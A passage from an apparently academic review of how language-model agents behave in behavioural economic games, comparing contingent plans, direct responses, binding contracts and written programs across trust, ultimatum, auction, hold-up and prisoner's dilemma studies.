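In the working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested the open-weight Qwen2.5 models at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). Higher temperatures spread the answers more widely around one typical answer, but did not reproduce the mixture of types found in human groups. Fifty plans from GPT-4o are therefore more like repeated answers from one person than a sample of 50 people.

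About 200 calls per method would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the 14-point gap at Muhlenberg College. The experiment would be cheap, but its result would apply only to one model under one prompt. A claim about language models in general would require the same test on many models.

### Turning the two methods into prompts

For a human trustee, a direct response means that someone has actually given up money. For a model, the transfer is a line of text under either method, and the researcher may have made it up. What still differs is how many moves the prompt covers and whether it presents a move as having happened. That gives three kinds of prompt:

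| Prompt | Example | Trustee's earlier answers in view |
|---|---|---|
| Full schedule | "State your return for each transfer from $1 to $10." | The rows already filled in |
| One hypothetical move | "If the investor sends $5, how much will you return?" | None |
| One reported move | "The investor sent $5. How much will you return?" | None |

Only the first is the strategy method as economists use it with people, and only the last is a direct response. Prompts with one hypothetical move fall between the two and are easy to mislabel. For example, the prompt in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) explains the rules and asks how much of $150 the trustee, called a "Banker", would return if the investor has invested $50. A model could treat that investment as real or hypothetical.

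Teo uses "strategy method" for prompts that each state one average contribution by the other players in a public goods game. These averages ran from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of 2, and the model answered each prompt 20 times. People in a typical strategy-method experiment, by contrast, see all the cases on one sheet.

Teo's results also show that temperature, a routine model setting, can change conditionality. The largest model in the study, with 32 billion parameters, gave between 0.47 (at the highest temperature) and 0.70 (at a temperature of 0.5) more tokens for each extra token from the others, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Researchers who compared plans collected at one of these temperatures with direct responses collected at the other could easily mistake the effect of temperature for an effect of the method.

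A researcher who uses all three prompts can separate two effects. Comparing the full schedule with the single hypothetical moves shows the effect of answering many cases together, and comparing a hypothetical move with a reported one shows the effect of telling the model that the move has happened. Comparing only the full schedule with the reported move would combine the two effects.

### How earlier rows steer later ones

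A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), and every token can depend on all the text before it. Write *r*₁ for the return in the first row of a schedule, *r*₂ for the return in the second, and so on. The probability that the model writes a particular ten-row schedule is

P(*r*₁) × P(*r*₂ | *r*₁) × … × P(*r*₁₀ | *r*₁, …, *r*₉)

where the bar means "given". With separate calls, each return has its own probability and nothing stands after the bar. The standard argument that hidden plans change nothing assumes that the trustee chooses each entry on its own merits. A model that fills in a schedule satisfies this only if the rows it has already written leave the later ones unaffected. A person can also go back and correct the first row after reaching the last, which a model can't do unless it writes a draft first.

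Even the order of the rows could affect how generous a model looks. Suppose a model must return whole dollars and the first row is a transfer of $1, which becomes $3. It can't return exactly half, so it returns $1. If it then keeps to one third for consistency, it returns $10 out of $30 in the last row. If the schedule began with the $10 transfer instead, the model might return $15 and continue returning about half.

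There is good evidence, from survey questions rather than games, that a model's earlier answers affect its later ones. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) tested 22 open-weight models with pairs of yes/no questions on one subject, such as whether chess is a sport and whether it is physically demanding. He wrote the first answer into the model's side of the conversation, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and measured how much the odds of a "Yes" to the second question changed. The two conversations differed in a single token, so it must have caused any change.

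The first answer shifted the second, and Armstrong traced most of the shift to one pattern in each model's internal activity. When he removed the pattern, at most 17 percent of the effect remained in any model. But when he strengthened it by a fixed amount, the second answer moved in the opposite direction for 14 to 49 percent of questions in three models trained to follow instructions. In another model, this happened for 96 percent of questions, and changing only the general instructions at the start of the conversation could reverse the effect.

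A generous first row might therefore make later rows more generous in one model and less generous in another, so a schedule may not always make a model's answers more uniform.

Models' own past choices may also influence how they play games. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that models' choices in repeated games depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. This is weaker evidence than Armstrong's, because a model that simply prefers to cooperate will keep cooperating even if its earlier moves don't influence it.

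The same problem could affect the trust results of Lu and colleagues, even though their trustee had only one choice to plan. Their answer format has the model state what it would do first as the trustor and then as the trustee. GPT-4o chose to invest 97 percent of the time, so it had nearly always written a trusting choice of its own just before deciding as the trustee, whereas a human direct responder has only seen another person make that choice.

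Researchers can reduce the problem by shuffling the rows and asking about each role in a separate call. They can also compare the first row of a schedule with the answer to a single hypothetical move, since neither has an earlier row to follow. With open-weight models, they could also remove Armstrong's pattern while the model fills in the schedule. If the rows then matched the answers from separate calls, steering would explain why they had differed. However, the pattern might not work the same way for dollar amounts, and in two models removing it also changed some answers to single questions.

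### Reasoning before the answer

We should expect the two methods to differ less when a model reasons before it answers. If told that the investor sent $5, the model might first work out what it would return for $2 and for $10, settle on a rule, and apply the rule to $5. It would then have made a contingent plan even though the prompt asked only for a direct response. If asked for a full schedule, the model can consider each transfer as if it had just arrived and correct its draft before giving the final version.

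The results for o3-mini and o4-mini don't test this. Both models planned, so there is no direct response to compare, and they differ from GPT-4o in training as well as in use of reasoning. They also predicted that few participants would share (3 percent for o3-mini and 12 percent for o4-mini). Armstrong's evidence on steering doesn't settle the question either, because he switched reasoning off in the Qwen3 models that offer it.

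A better test would run one model under both methods, with reasoning on and off. Where the reasoning is readable, the researcher could also count how often the model considers transfers other than the one in the prompt. Switching reasoning off would affect the two methods differently, because a model that writes ten rows still has some room to work out a rule as it goes, unlike one that must reply with a single number.

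### When a model's plan binds

A schedule written by a model becomes binding if a program looks up the row that matches the transfer and pays the amount listed there without consulting the model again. Code written by the model can serve the same purpose.

If the researcher instead reports the actual transfer and asks the model to decide, the schedule no longer binds. If the schedule is still in the conversation, the model may follow it or depart from it, much like Fong's trustees, who could revise their plans for a fee. In a new conversation without the schedule, the model has no record of its plan. A different return would then show that the two prompts produce different answers, and calling it a change of mind would be misleading.

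Lu and colleagues told the model that its points would be converted to dollars, but the dollars were hypothetical, so no plan cost it any money. Most such experiments have this limit, under either method, which makes the comparison with paid human participants less exact.

### Which human explanations have been tried on models

Consistency between answers is the explanation with the best causal evidence, but that evidence, from Armstrong, does not come from a trust game. There is also some evidence on errors. If models made fewer mistakes at higher stakes, their choices should also become more uniform. When Lu and colleagues raised the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $50 and then to $5,000, GPT-4o's sharing rate went from 95 to 88 to 97 percent. These rates show no steady trend, but the model may simply ignore hypothetical money.

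GPT-4o's choices show an apparent counterpart to guilt. Lu and colleagues fitted a formula to them that includes a "guilt" weight, which was 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people. The formula subtracts this weight for every point by which a player ends up ahead of her partner. A trustee who takes 80 points and leaves 20 is 60 ahead. Ignoring the formula's small moral term, the 80 points are worth 80 − 0.61 × 60 = 43.4 with GPT-4o's weight and 80 − 0.24 × 60 = 65.6 with the human weight. Sharing is worth 50, so a trustee with GPT-4o's weight shares, while one with the human weight takes the 80.

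However, that is a dislike of being ahead, whereas the guilt that Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe depends on what the partner expected. The researchers asked GPT-4o what other participants would do, but not what its partner expected from it. If a weight depends only on final payoffs, there is also no reason for a plan to differ from a direct response. To test for guilt, a researcher could tell the model how much the trustor expects back and vary that amount under both methods.

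None of these trustee studies tests for anything like gratitude or anger. A minimal test would compare a hypothetical transfer with a reported one, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Even a clear difference would not show that the model had felt something, since a prompt that reports a gift might just resemble training data in which people return favours. The usual remedy of making people wait until they cool down doesn't apply to models, because nothing happens to a model between calls.

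The same studies leave open whether models plan generously for the sake of a good self-image. In people, that motive should produce more generous plans when they are unlikely to be trusted. GPT-4o estimated that 59 percent of other participants would invest, but Lu and colleagues did not vary the chance of being trusted. They suggest that GPT-4o may follow a fixed rule of cooperating whenever it can. If so, it should plan the same return whether the prompt puts that chance at 5 or 95 percent.

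## Language-model bargaining with thresholds, plans and contracts

Bargaining experiments with language models cover a wider range of plans than the one-shot trust studies. At one extreme, a model writes down a plan that it is free to ignore. At the other, a program carries out an agreement that both sides have read. Non-binding plans did little to increase cooperation. Binding agreements increased it much more, but only when they made one side's reward depend on its own actions.

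### Trade plans that do not bind

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The buyer and seller had to settle ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. Each had a private ranking of the terms, so a good deal required both to give way on terms that mattered less to them in return for terms that mattered more. The task calls for reciprocity, but it is not a trust dilemma, because nothing changes hands until both sides agree.

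In some conditions, both agents had to complete a trade plan before every offer. They named one term to concede and one to demand, and combined them in a package of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that". In some conditions, both agents also saw a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. Each condition had 100 negotiations:

| Condition | No deal | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Distance from an efficient deal |
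|---|---|---|---|---|
| No summary, no plan | 5% | 0.650 | 0.450 | 0.084 |
| No summary, plan | 5% | 0.667 | 0.414 | 0.095 |
| Summary, no plan | 13% | 0.725 | 0.440 | 0.053 |
| Summary, plan | 20% | 0.696 | 0.463 | 0.058 |

(Utility is 0 at the point where an agent would walk away and 1 for its ideal deal. A deal is efficient if no other deal would help one side without hurting the other. The last three columns average over completed deals only.)

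The plan brought no clear gain in efficiency. Among agents with the summary, seven more negotiations per hundred failed with the plan than without it, although chance alone would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. If each failure counts as zero for both sides, their combined utility fell from about 1.01 without the plan to 0.93 with it. Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with another model, DeepSeek-R1, and again found no clear gain.

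One exchange shows how two reasonable plans can conflict. The buyer planned to concede on the down payment to get more for its old car, and offered 15 percent down for a $7,000 trade-in. The seller then planned to add accessories and demand a lower trade-in value, and offered $5,000. Each plan gave up something on one issue to gain on another, but both sought their gain on the trade-in value.

Ignorance of the partner was not the main obstacle. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70 percent of what informed buyers wrote about the seller's priorities was correct. But when only the seller received the summary, the buyer's utility rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. Sellers used the information to please the buyer without getting much in return.

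Writing a plan had little effect in the experiment, where plans were neither enforced nor shown to the partner. But these plans were much weaker than the contingent plans of the strategy method. Each covered a single trade, not a response to every possible counteroffer, and the agent wrote a new one before its next offer. A complete plan that the agent had to follow could still work better.

### Keeping a plan and having a cooperative one

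Experiments that measure whether models do what they planned can't show whether planning makes them cooperate, because a trustee who plans to return nothing and then returns nothing has also kept her plan.

In *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), models bid against two rivals in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. If it is worth $40 and the highest rival bid is $38, a bid of $40 wins and earns $2, while a cautious bid of $35 loses and earns nothing. Bidding less can't lower the price, because the rival's bid sets it.

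Before bidding, each model wrote a short plan. When the plan included a dollar amount, the bid matched it almost exactly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 across four models. But the most common plan was to bid a little below the item's value to keep a profit margin. In this auction, that only makes a model lose items it could have won at a profit. The strategy makes sense in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids.

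The close match between plans and bids is also weak evidence that models keep plans when doing so is hard. Each model wrote its plan and its bid in the same reply, so nothing happened in between that gave it a reason to deviate. In a better test, the trustee would write its plan, then receive the trustor's money, and then make its decision, as in Fong's experiment with people.

When Zhu and colleagues added a reminder that a bid determines whether you win and not what you pay, the average bidding error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, but the plans were no more likely to explain why bidding the true value is safe. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed it from 2 to 43 percent, but the average error hardly changed ($3.24 against $3.07).

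The clearer account of the rules therefore explains the result in the successful case. Every bidder wrote a plan, so the experiment doesn't show whether planning itself helped. Zhu and colleagues also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, partly because these still made enough errors to study.

### Commitments that exist only in the prompt

A researcher can also tell a model that its partner has made a commitment, without a mechanism to enforce it. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on six simple two-player games. In one, two rival states decide at the same time whether to limit autonomous weapons. The researchers measured how often two copies of a model reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

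They then tested six models with added prompt text describing different ways to help the players cooperate. Without any such text, the models reached the best outcome in 62 percent of scenarios. Describing binding agreements raised this by only 3 percentage points, while describing a trusted mediator, who privately recommends an action to each player, raised it by 31 points.

In Chicken, two players drive towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Binding agreements raised the share of games that ended in a crash from 6 to 38 percent, and non-binding messages raised it to 26 percent. Cobben and colleagues report that models often went straight when told that the other player would swerve.

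This follows from the payoffs. Suppose two players each earn 3 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player earns 1 and the other earns 5. If you are sure your partner will swerve, going straight earns you 5 instead of 3. When each player is sure the other will swerve, both go straight and crash.

Each player's beliefs about its partner therefore reduced cooperation in Chicken. Enforcement did not contribute, because a player who was really bound to swerve could not have crashed. The gain from binding agreements is small on average but probably larger in the other games, since Chicken accounts for a quarter of the scenarios.

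The result also shows why it matters that a plan is contingent. A trustee who will repay only if you trust her gives you a reason to trust her. If a partner will cooperate whatever you do, you have no such reason to cooperate. In Chicken, a promise to swerve is formally binding but unconditional, so it gives the other player a reason not to swerve.

### Thresholds in the ultimatum game

A responder in the ultimatum game who sets her minimum acceptable offer in advance makes a binding plan that the proposer cannot see. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models for the smallest share of $100 they would accept. GPT-4o answered $1 in all 100 runs. Two smaller models, from the Llama and Qwen families, also set lower thresholds than people on average, but DeepSeek-V3 did not.

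These answers show what models plan to accept, not how they respond to actual offers. The closest evidence on actual offers is a contract experiment in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). In 864 of its games, a buyer agent could name a price for the seller agent to accept or refuse. Almost all the offers were $0 or $1,000 for a product worth at least $10,000 to the buyer, and the sellers accepted every one. A seller loses nothing by refusing $0, so even a slight wish to punish the buyer could have led to a refusal.

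In both experiments, some models tolerated very unequal offers, but this doesn't show that planned and direct responses are the same. Yao and colleagues used newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and told them to maximise profit. A proper comparison would test whether GPT-4o accepts actual offers of $1, $10 and $30. A model that plans to accept $1 could still refuse a real offer of $10, so GPT-4o's low threshold leaves plenty of room for a difference in the direction that some human experiments suggest.

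Wang and colleagues varied the "answer type". In one version, the responder could name any minimum. In the other, it had to choose from 21 options running from $0 to $100 in steps of $5. In both versions, the responder states its threshold without seeing an offer, so the comparison is between two ways of writing down a plan and does not test the strategy method.

The list of options significantly changed 11 of 20 average answers across the models and games. GPT-4o had to change its threshold because $1 was not on the list. Giving models personas, such as an occupation or an age, affected responders more than players in any other role. It significantly changed responders' average thresholds in about half of the comparisons.

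Another comparison in the same paper is more relevant to long plans. Wang and colleagues gave models 25 budget problems, either one at a time or all in a single prompt. In one set, the model divided points between itself and another agent at varying exchange rates. They scored the choices for consistency, with 1 meaning that some stable set of preferences could explain them all. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored close to 1 either way. But when all the problems were in a single prompt, Llama's score fell from 0.968 to 0.756 and Qwen's from 0.994 to 0.889.

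These scores suggest that a small model may produce a less coherent plan when it has to fill in many rows at once. A researcher could mistake that incoherence for weaker reciprocity. The scores do not measure reciprocity itself, because none of these problems involved responding to a partner's move.

### Naming a limit or answering one price at a time

The auction experiment includes a comparison that is closer in structure to the strategy method, although Zhu and colleagues do not present it that way. A sealed bid is a threshold, the highest price the bidder is prepared to pay, and the auctioneer applies it automatically. In an ascending auction, the bidder decides at each price increase whether to stay in. Both formats use essentially the same rules to determine the winner and the payment.

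All four models bid too little on average when they had to name a limit, and came closer to the best strategy when they answered one price at a time:

| Model | Average shortfall in sealed bids | Average shortfall in the ascending auction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.5 | $0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.6 | $1.2 |
| GPT-4o | $3.3 | $0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.3 | $0.3 |

This is probably partly because the step-by-step choice is easier. A bidder only has to check whether the current price is below the item's value, without working out how a single bid would fare against every possible rival.

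The improvement came from the form of the decision, since nobody enforced the plans more firmly or revealed them to rivals. If ultimatum thresholds have the same weakness, a model might reject offers in a plan that it would accept when actually offered them, or the reverse, without any change in the weight it gives fairness. Roel and Chen found, by contrast, that people seemed to make fewer mistakes when they planned. But their planners chose between two clearly labelled actions, while the bidders had to pick one number from thousands.

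### The hold-up problem as a trust dilemma

A contract can make a plan both binding and visible. Yao and colleagues studied contracts in what economists call the hold-up problem. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a product for one buyer, which raises the product's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the product. If the buyer sets the price afterwards, the seller has already spent the $8,000 and gains by accepting almost any offer.

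The seller acts as the trustor, and the buyer acts as the trustee, who decides how much to repay. Suppose the buyer offers $1,000 for an unadapted product, which leaves the seller with $1,000 and the buyer with $9,000. If the seller adapts the product, any price between $9,000 and $13,000 leaves both better off. But the buyer earns the most by still offering $1,000, in which case the seller loses $7,000.

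Yao and colleagues tested five sets of rules, with 288 games for each. Hoppe and Schmitz had tested four of them on people in 2011, using the same numbers in euros. The last two columns show how often both sides took part and the seller adapted the product:

| Contract | What happens after the seller's decision | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The buyer names a price, and the seller accepts or refuses | 41.5% | 0% |
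| Reference price | The same, but the rules mention $15,000 as a common, non-binding price | Not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price | The sale takes place at $15,000 automatically | 23.4% | 0% |
| Binding option | The buyer can buy at $15,000 or not at all | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option | The buyer can buy at $15,000 or name another price | 67.2% | 0% |

The binding option works like a contingent plan. The buyer will pay $15,000 for an adapted product, which is worth $22,000, but not for an unadapted one, which is worth only $10,000. The seller therefore earns $7,000 by adapting and nothing otherwise. If the buyer can renegotiate, it lets the option lapse and offers almost nothing, whether or not the seller has adapted the product.

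Enforcement made the difference between the two options. The seller saw the same price in advance under both, but only one prevented the buyer from offering less. Enforcement was not enough by itself, however. The fixed price was also binding and visible, but the seller received $15,000 with or without the adaptation. The seller therefore had no reason to adapt, and every buyer refused to sign.

The seller's knowledge of the contract probably mattered too. Sellers expected adaptation to raise their revenue by $15,000 under the binding option, and by less than $300 on average when the buyer could set the price. But no game included a binding option that the seller couldn't see, so the experiment, unlike Casari and Cason's partnership game, doesn't separate the effect of this knowledge from the effect of enforcement.

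### Why people and models reacted differently

The renegotiable option helped people even though it should have been worthless to someone who expects a selfish buyer. Hoppe and Schmitz argued that the contract gave both sides a reference point for what they were entitled to. An announced price may then encourage the buyer to pay it and the seller to expect payment, even when nothing forces the buyer to pay.

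Neither mentioning $15,000 as a reference price nor offering the renegotiable option affected the two models' investment. Only enforcement did, whereas people also responded somewhat to an agreement that could later be renegotiated.

No seller adapted when the buyer could set the price, so Yao and colleagues separately told buyer agents that the seller had adapted. No buyer offered more than $1,000, even for a product worth $22,000. These offers were a direct response to trust, and they returned almost nothing to the seller. They can't be fairly compared with GPT-4o's generous plans in the trust game, because both the model and the prompts were different.

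The instruction to maximise profit does not seem to explain the result. When Yao and colleagues removed that instruction in a further experiment, sellers still adapted in every game with a binding option and in none with a renegotiable option or no contract. Half of the prompts still described the payoffs as profit, though, so the wording was not entirely neutral.

The models could also have learned a simple rule from textbooks, such as "invest when there is an option". To check this, Yao and colleagues changed the numbers. In one example, the option price was $10,000, but the unadapted product was worth $14,000 to the buyer. The buyer would buy it anyway, so adapting it would only cost the seller money. None of the 48 sellers who faced this kind of choice adapted, which suggests they were responding to the payoffs.

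A buyer might still not choose the contract that works. The binding option at $15,000 raises the two sides' combined earnings from $10,000 to $14,000 but reduces the buyer's share from $9,000 to $7,000. In the experiment, the buyer's only alternative was no deal at all. An option at $12,000 would solve the problem by giving the seller $4,000 and the buyer $10,000, so both would earn more than they would without a contract.

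These results are unusually uniform, but they come from only two models, and GPT-6.1 Sol took part in every pairing. Hundreds of identical choices show that the behaviour is stable across business scenarios, but other models might behave differently. Each pair also played only once, so sellers had no chance to reward a fair buyer with more business.

### Contracts that agents write themselves

Real agents may have to write their own contracts. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, using a board game played by two copies of the same model. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, and a player must give up a chip of the matching colour to enter a red or blue square. Both players can earn points for reaching the far corner and for each chip they have left.

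The players can promise to spend chips on some of each other's later moves. This creates a trust dilemma, because a player who has already received help gains by keeping its chips. Without a contract, players failed to honour 32 percent of these promises on average, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen-3-30B.

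Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the game, which they could enforce in two ways:

- Under code enforcement, another model turned the agreement into a list of squares and payments. Both players had to approve the list, and a program made each payment automatically. A player who could not pay scored zero.
- Under judge enforcement, the agreement stayed in ordinary language. Before each move, a judge model read the whole negotiation and decided whether the contract covered that move. If it did, the program transferred the chip.

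On boards where neither player could finish alone, both players finished 61 percent of the time without a contract. The rate rose to 79 percent with a contract enforced by code but fell to 46 percent with a judge. The figures come from 20 boards and six models, most of which played each board once under each rule.

Wyse and colleagues suggest that judge-enforced contracts did worse because players arranged less additional help during the game, not because the judge enforced the contracts badly. They found the judge highly accurate, and both types of contract covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 for each player. Each player needed two chips from the other, so most pairs still had to arrange further help during the game. They accepted 0.7 additional arrangements per game under the judge, compared with 1.4 under code enforcement.

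Players seem to have relied too heavily on the looser agreement, which a judge enforced. When they declined a further trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94 percent of the time under the judge and 74 percent of the time under code enforcement. A list of exact squares may make it easier to notice what a contract leaves out. If so, the gap between the two contracts came from how well players understood them, since both were binding and covered similar ground.

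The gain from code enforcement over no contract is harder to interpret, because players with a contract also had up to eight turns to discuss their routes before the game began. Some of the improvement may have come from that discussion. Having a program make the payments is still a good reason to expect more cooperation, since it removes the risk of a broken promise.

On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, code-enforced contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger player's score. Models therefore often agreed to help a partner for little in return, as the car sellers had.

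Enforced agreements were not always balanced either. In another version, players could promise each other a share of the points they would earn for finishing. On the unequal boards, 39 percent of these contracts gave points to only one side. To find out whether planning or enforcement helps the players finish, researchers would need a group that negotiates the same detailed list of payments but can break it.

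## Strategies written as programs and policies learned by training

A language model can write its whole strategy as a program and let the program play. This plan is complete, because the program returns a move for every possible history, and binding, because the model can't change it during the game. We know little about whether models cooperate more this way than when they choose each move themselves. The one project that tried both methods found more cooperation with programs in some cases and less in others. Theory predicts a large effect when the partner can read the program, but the main experiment with readable programs had no comparison group with hidden programs.

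### Programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Both players move at the same time, so a player can only repay trust in a later round.

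Each model wrote 25 strategies in ordinary language for each of three instructions: to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. GPT-4o then turned all of them into Python code. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o's own strategies cooperated this often:

| Instruction to the strategy's author | Against aggressive programs | Against cooperative programs | Against neutral programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 30% | 26% | 28% |
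| Cooperative | 37% | 100% | 99% |
| Neutral | 42% | 99% | 99% |

The neutral programs behaved almost exactly like the cooperative ones. Both usually cooperated in the first round and then roughly followed tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. Their cooperation fell by about 60 percentage points when the partner was aggressive.

Aggression also scored poorly. An aggressive program earned 2.09 points per round against a cooperative one, less than the 3 points that cooperative programs earned against each other.

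In another version, GPT-4o criticised and rewrote each strategy before the strategy was turned into code. The revised aggressive programs scored 2.57 points against cooperative ones, whose own scores rose from 1.55 to 2.53. Willis and colleagues attribute this rise to more cooperation by the aggressive programs, so the extra planning seems to have made the aggressive plans milder. The cooperative plans had almost no room to improve. But the experiment compares two ways of planning, since the model did not choose its moves during the game in either version.

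A binding program can also repeat a mistake that its author didn't foresee. When the researchers reversed a random tenth of all moves, the scores of Claude's cooperative programs against each other fell from 2.99 points to 2.07. Two tit-for-tat programs would average 2.25 under this much noise, because each accidental defection sets off retaliation and they eventually spend equal time in all four outcomes. Someone choosing round by round could notice the accident and forgive it, but a program can do so only if its author thought of it in advance.

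Claude's programs performed better under noise when it first wrote a strategy for a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and then adapted that strategy to the game. The cooperative programs written this way earned 2.51 points against each other in noisy games.

The researchers preferred programs partly because earlier work had found that models choosing one move at a time can miss simple patterns, such as a partner who copies them. That finding is a good reason to expect written strategies to be more reciprocal, but the researchers didn't test this by having the same models play round by round.

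### Hundreds of agents

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to groups of up to 256 players and to newer, small models. The instruction was now either collective (using words such as "altruistic") or selfish (using words such as "opportunistic"). For each instruction and game, each model wrote 512 strategies and coded them itself.

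The three games were group dilemmas. In the public goods game, the common pot doubles before the group shares it. In the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the resource game, players harvest lightly or heavily from a stock that regrows. The table shows how often the programs cooperated:

| Model | Instruction | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
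|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

These percentages are easy to misread because they give equal weight to every history that could occur in a seven-round game with four players. Of the 5,461 such histories, 4,096 lead into the last round, so last-round behaviour accounts for three quarters of the weight in each percentage. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs cooperated far more than those of the other two models in every round except the last. Groups made up only of these programs did well, although their cooperation rate in the table is only 14 percent. Groups of GPT's selfish programs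 earned close to the lowest possible total.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users who earned more. In the public goods game, 40 percent of users ended up with the collective instruction when they played in groups of four. In groups of 64, only 11 percent did, and total earnings fell to 4 percent of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best.

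This is partly because a player who contributes one unit gets half of it back in a group of four, but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them.

The programs were binding, but this did not keep large groups cooperating. Each program received only the number of others who had cooperated in earlier rounds, not their code, so it could not reward a particular player or check another player's plan in advance.

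### Strategies inferred from single answers

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, described one previous round to a model and asked for its next move, repeating the question 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes of that round. They asked separately about the first round. The answers together give a strategy, but the model never wrote it as a plan. In trust-game terms, each prompt describes a move and asks for a direct response.

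The prompts called the two options L and R and avoided the usual language of the game. Four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. All five kept cooperating after mutual cooperation. They differed more after a defection:

- Claude Sonnet 4 always defected after a partner had exploited it, but cooperated again after both had defected.
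- GPT-4o defected after every outcome except mutual cooperation.
- Llama 3.3 was the most forgiving towards a partner who had exploited it, cooperating 13 times out of 50.

GPT-4o appears in both this study and the 2025 study by Willis and colleagues, which allows a rough comparison. The neutral and cooperative programs it wrote for Willis and colleagues broadly followed tit-for-tat, which returns to cooperation after exploiting a cooperative partner. When Pal and colleagues asked it for single answers, it kept defecting in that situation. Its written strategies therefore look more forgiving, but the prompts also differed in other ways. Willis and colleagues let the model describe a strategy at length, while Pal and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer with no explanation.

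Wording can produce a difference that large. When Pal and colleagues added the sentence "Maximize your own number of points", GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini switched to defecting almost all the time.

The researchers also had the models play ten-round games against each other, choosing one move at a time. Every model cooperated in every round when told that the game would last at least ten rounds. When told that it would last exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected in the last round. The full cooperation agrees with the inferred strategies, but because no model defected before the last round, the games tested only the first move and the response to mutual cooperation. They don't show whether the models would have retaliated or forgiven as their single answers suggested.

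The two methods gave much the same results for people in the closest experiments, by Reuben and Suetens and by Anwar and colleagues. Anwar and colleagues counted only the planned choices for situations that players later met, and the same check would suit language models. A researcher could let a model play round by round, feed the resulting histories to a program the same model had written, and count how often the program's move matches the model's. This would avoid giving weight to histories that never occur.

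### The same model as programmer and player

Maxime Morge's *PyGAAMAS*, a software project for testing language models in economic games, asks the same models both to write programs and to make single choices. In a dictator game over $100, GPT-4.5 typically kept $50 when it chose directly, but its program kept about $70. Llama 3.3 typically kept $60 when it chose directly and $50 in its program. Four other models split the money equally under both methods.

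The ultimatum game is more relevant to reciprocity, because the responder reacts to another player's offer. Morge tested how models responded to an offer of $40 out of $100 and also examined the rules in their programs:

| Model | Typical direct response to $40 | Rule in the program |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Accept | Accepts offers as low as $20 |
| Llama 3.3 | Accept | Accepts from $30 |
| Llama 3 | Accept | Refuses anything below $50 |
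| Qwen3 | Accept | Refuses anything below $50 |
| Mistral-Small | Refuse | Accepts some offers between $25 and $49 at random |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Refuse | Refuses anything below $50 |

Llama 3 and Qwen3 were tougher in their plans than when they faced an actual offer, while Mistral-Small was more lenient in its plans. In several laboratory experiments, human responders punished more when they faced a real move than when they planned ahead, which is the opposite of what Llama 3 and Qwen3 did.

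Some of these differences may come from mistakes. In another test, Morge told the models which preference to follow, such as maximising the total or helping the player with less, and gave them four ways to divide the money. Mistral-Small chose the option that fitted an egalitarian preference in only 16 percent of direct choices, but its program always chose correctly. Qwen3, by contrast, did worse when it wrote a program. In a game where one option was always better, it chose that option in 50 to 100 percent of direct choices, depending on the prompt, but its program always chose the worse one.

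This resembles Roel and Chen's finding that people seemed to make fewer mistakes when they planned, except that some models made more mistakes. Several models also failed to write any valid code, and dropping them from the comparison may leave the models that are best at following instructions.

The project doesn't settle the question about trust because it has no trust game, and most of its models couldn't write a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma. The few strategies they produced did not reflect the instructions about what role to play. Morge repeated each direct choice 30 times, but rerunning a fixed program gives the same answer each time, so a single odd draft can look like a stable preference. The models are also much less capable than current ones, which should have less trouble writing a valid program.

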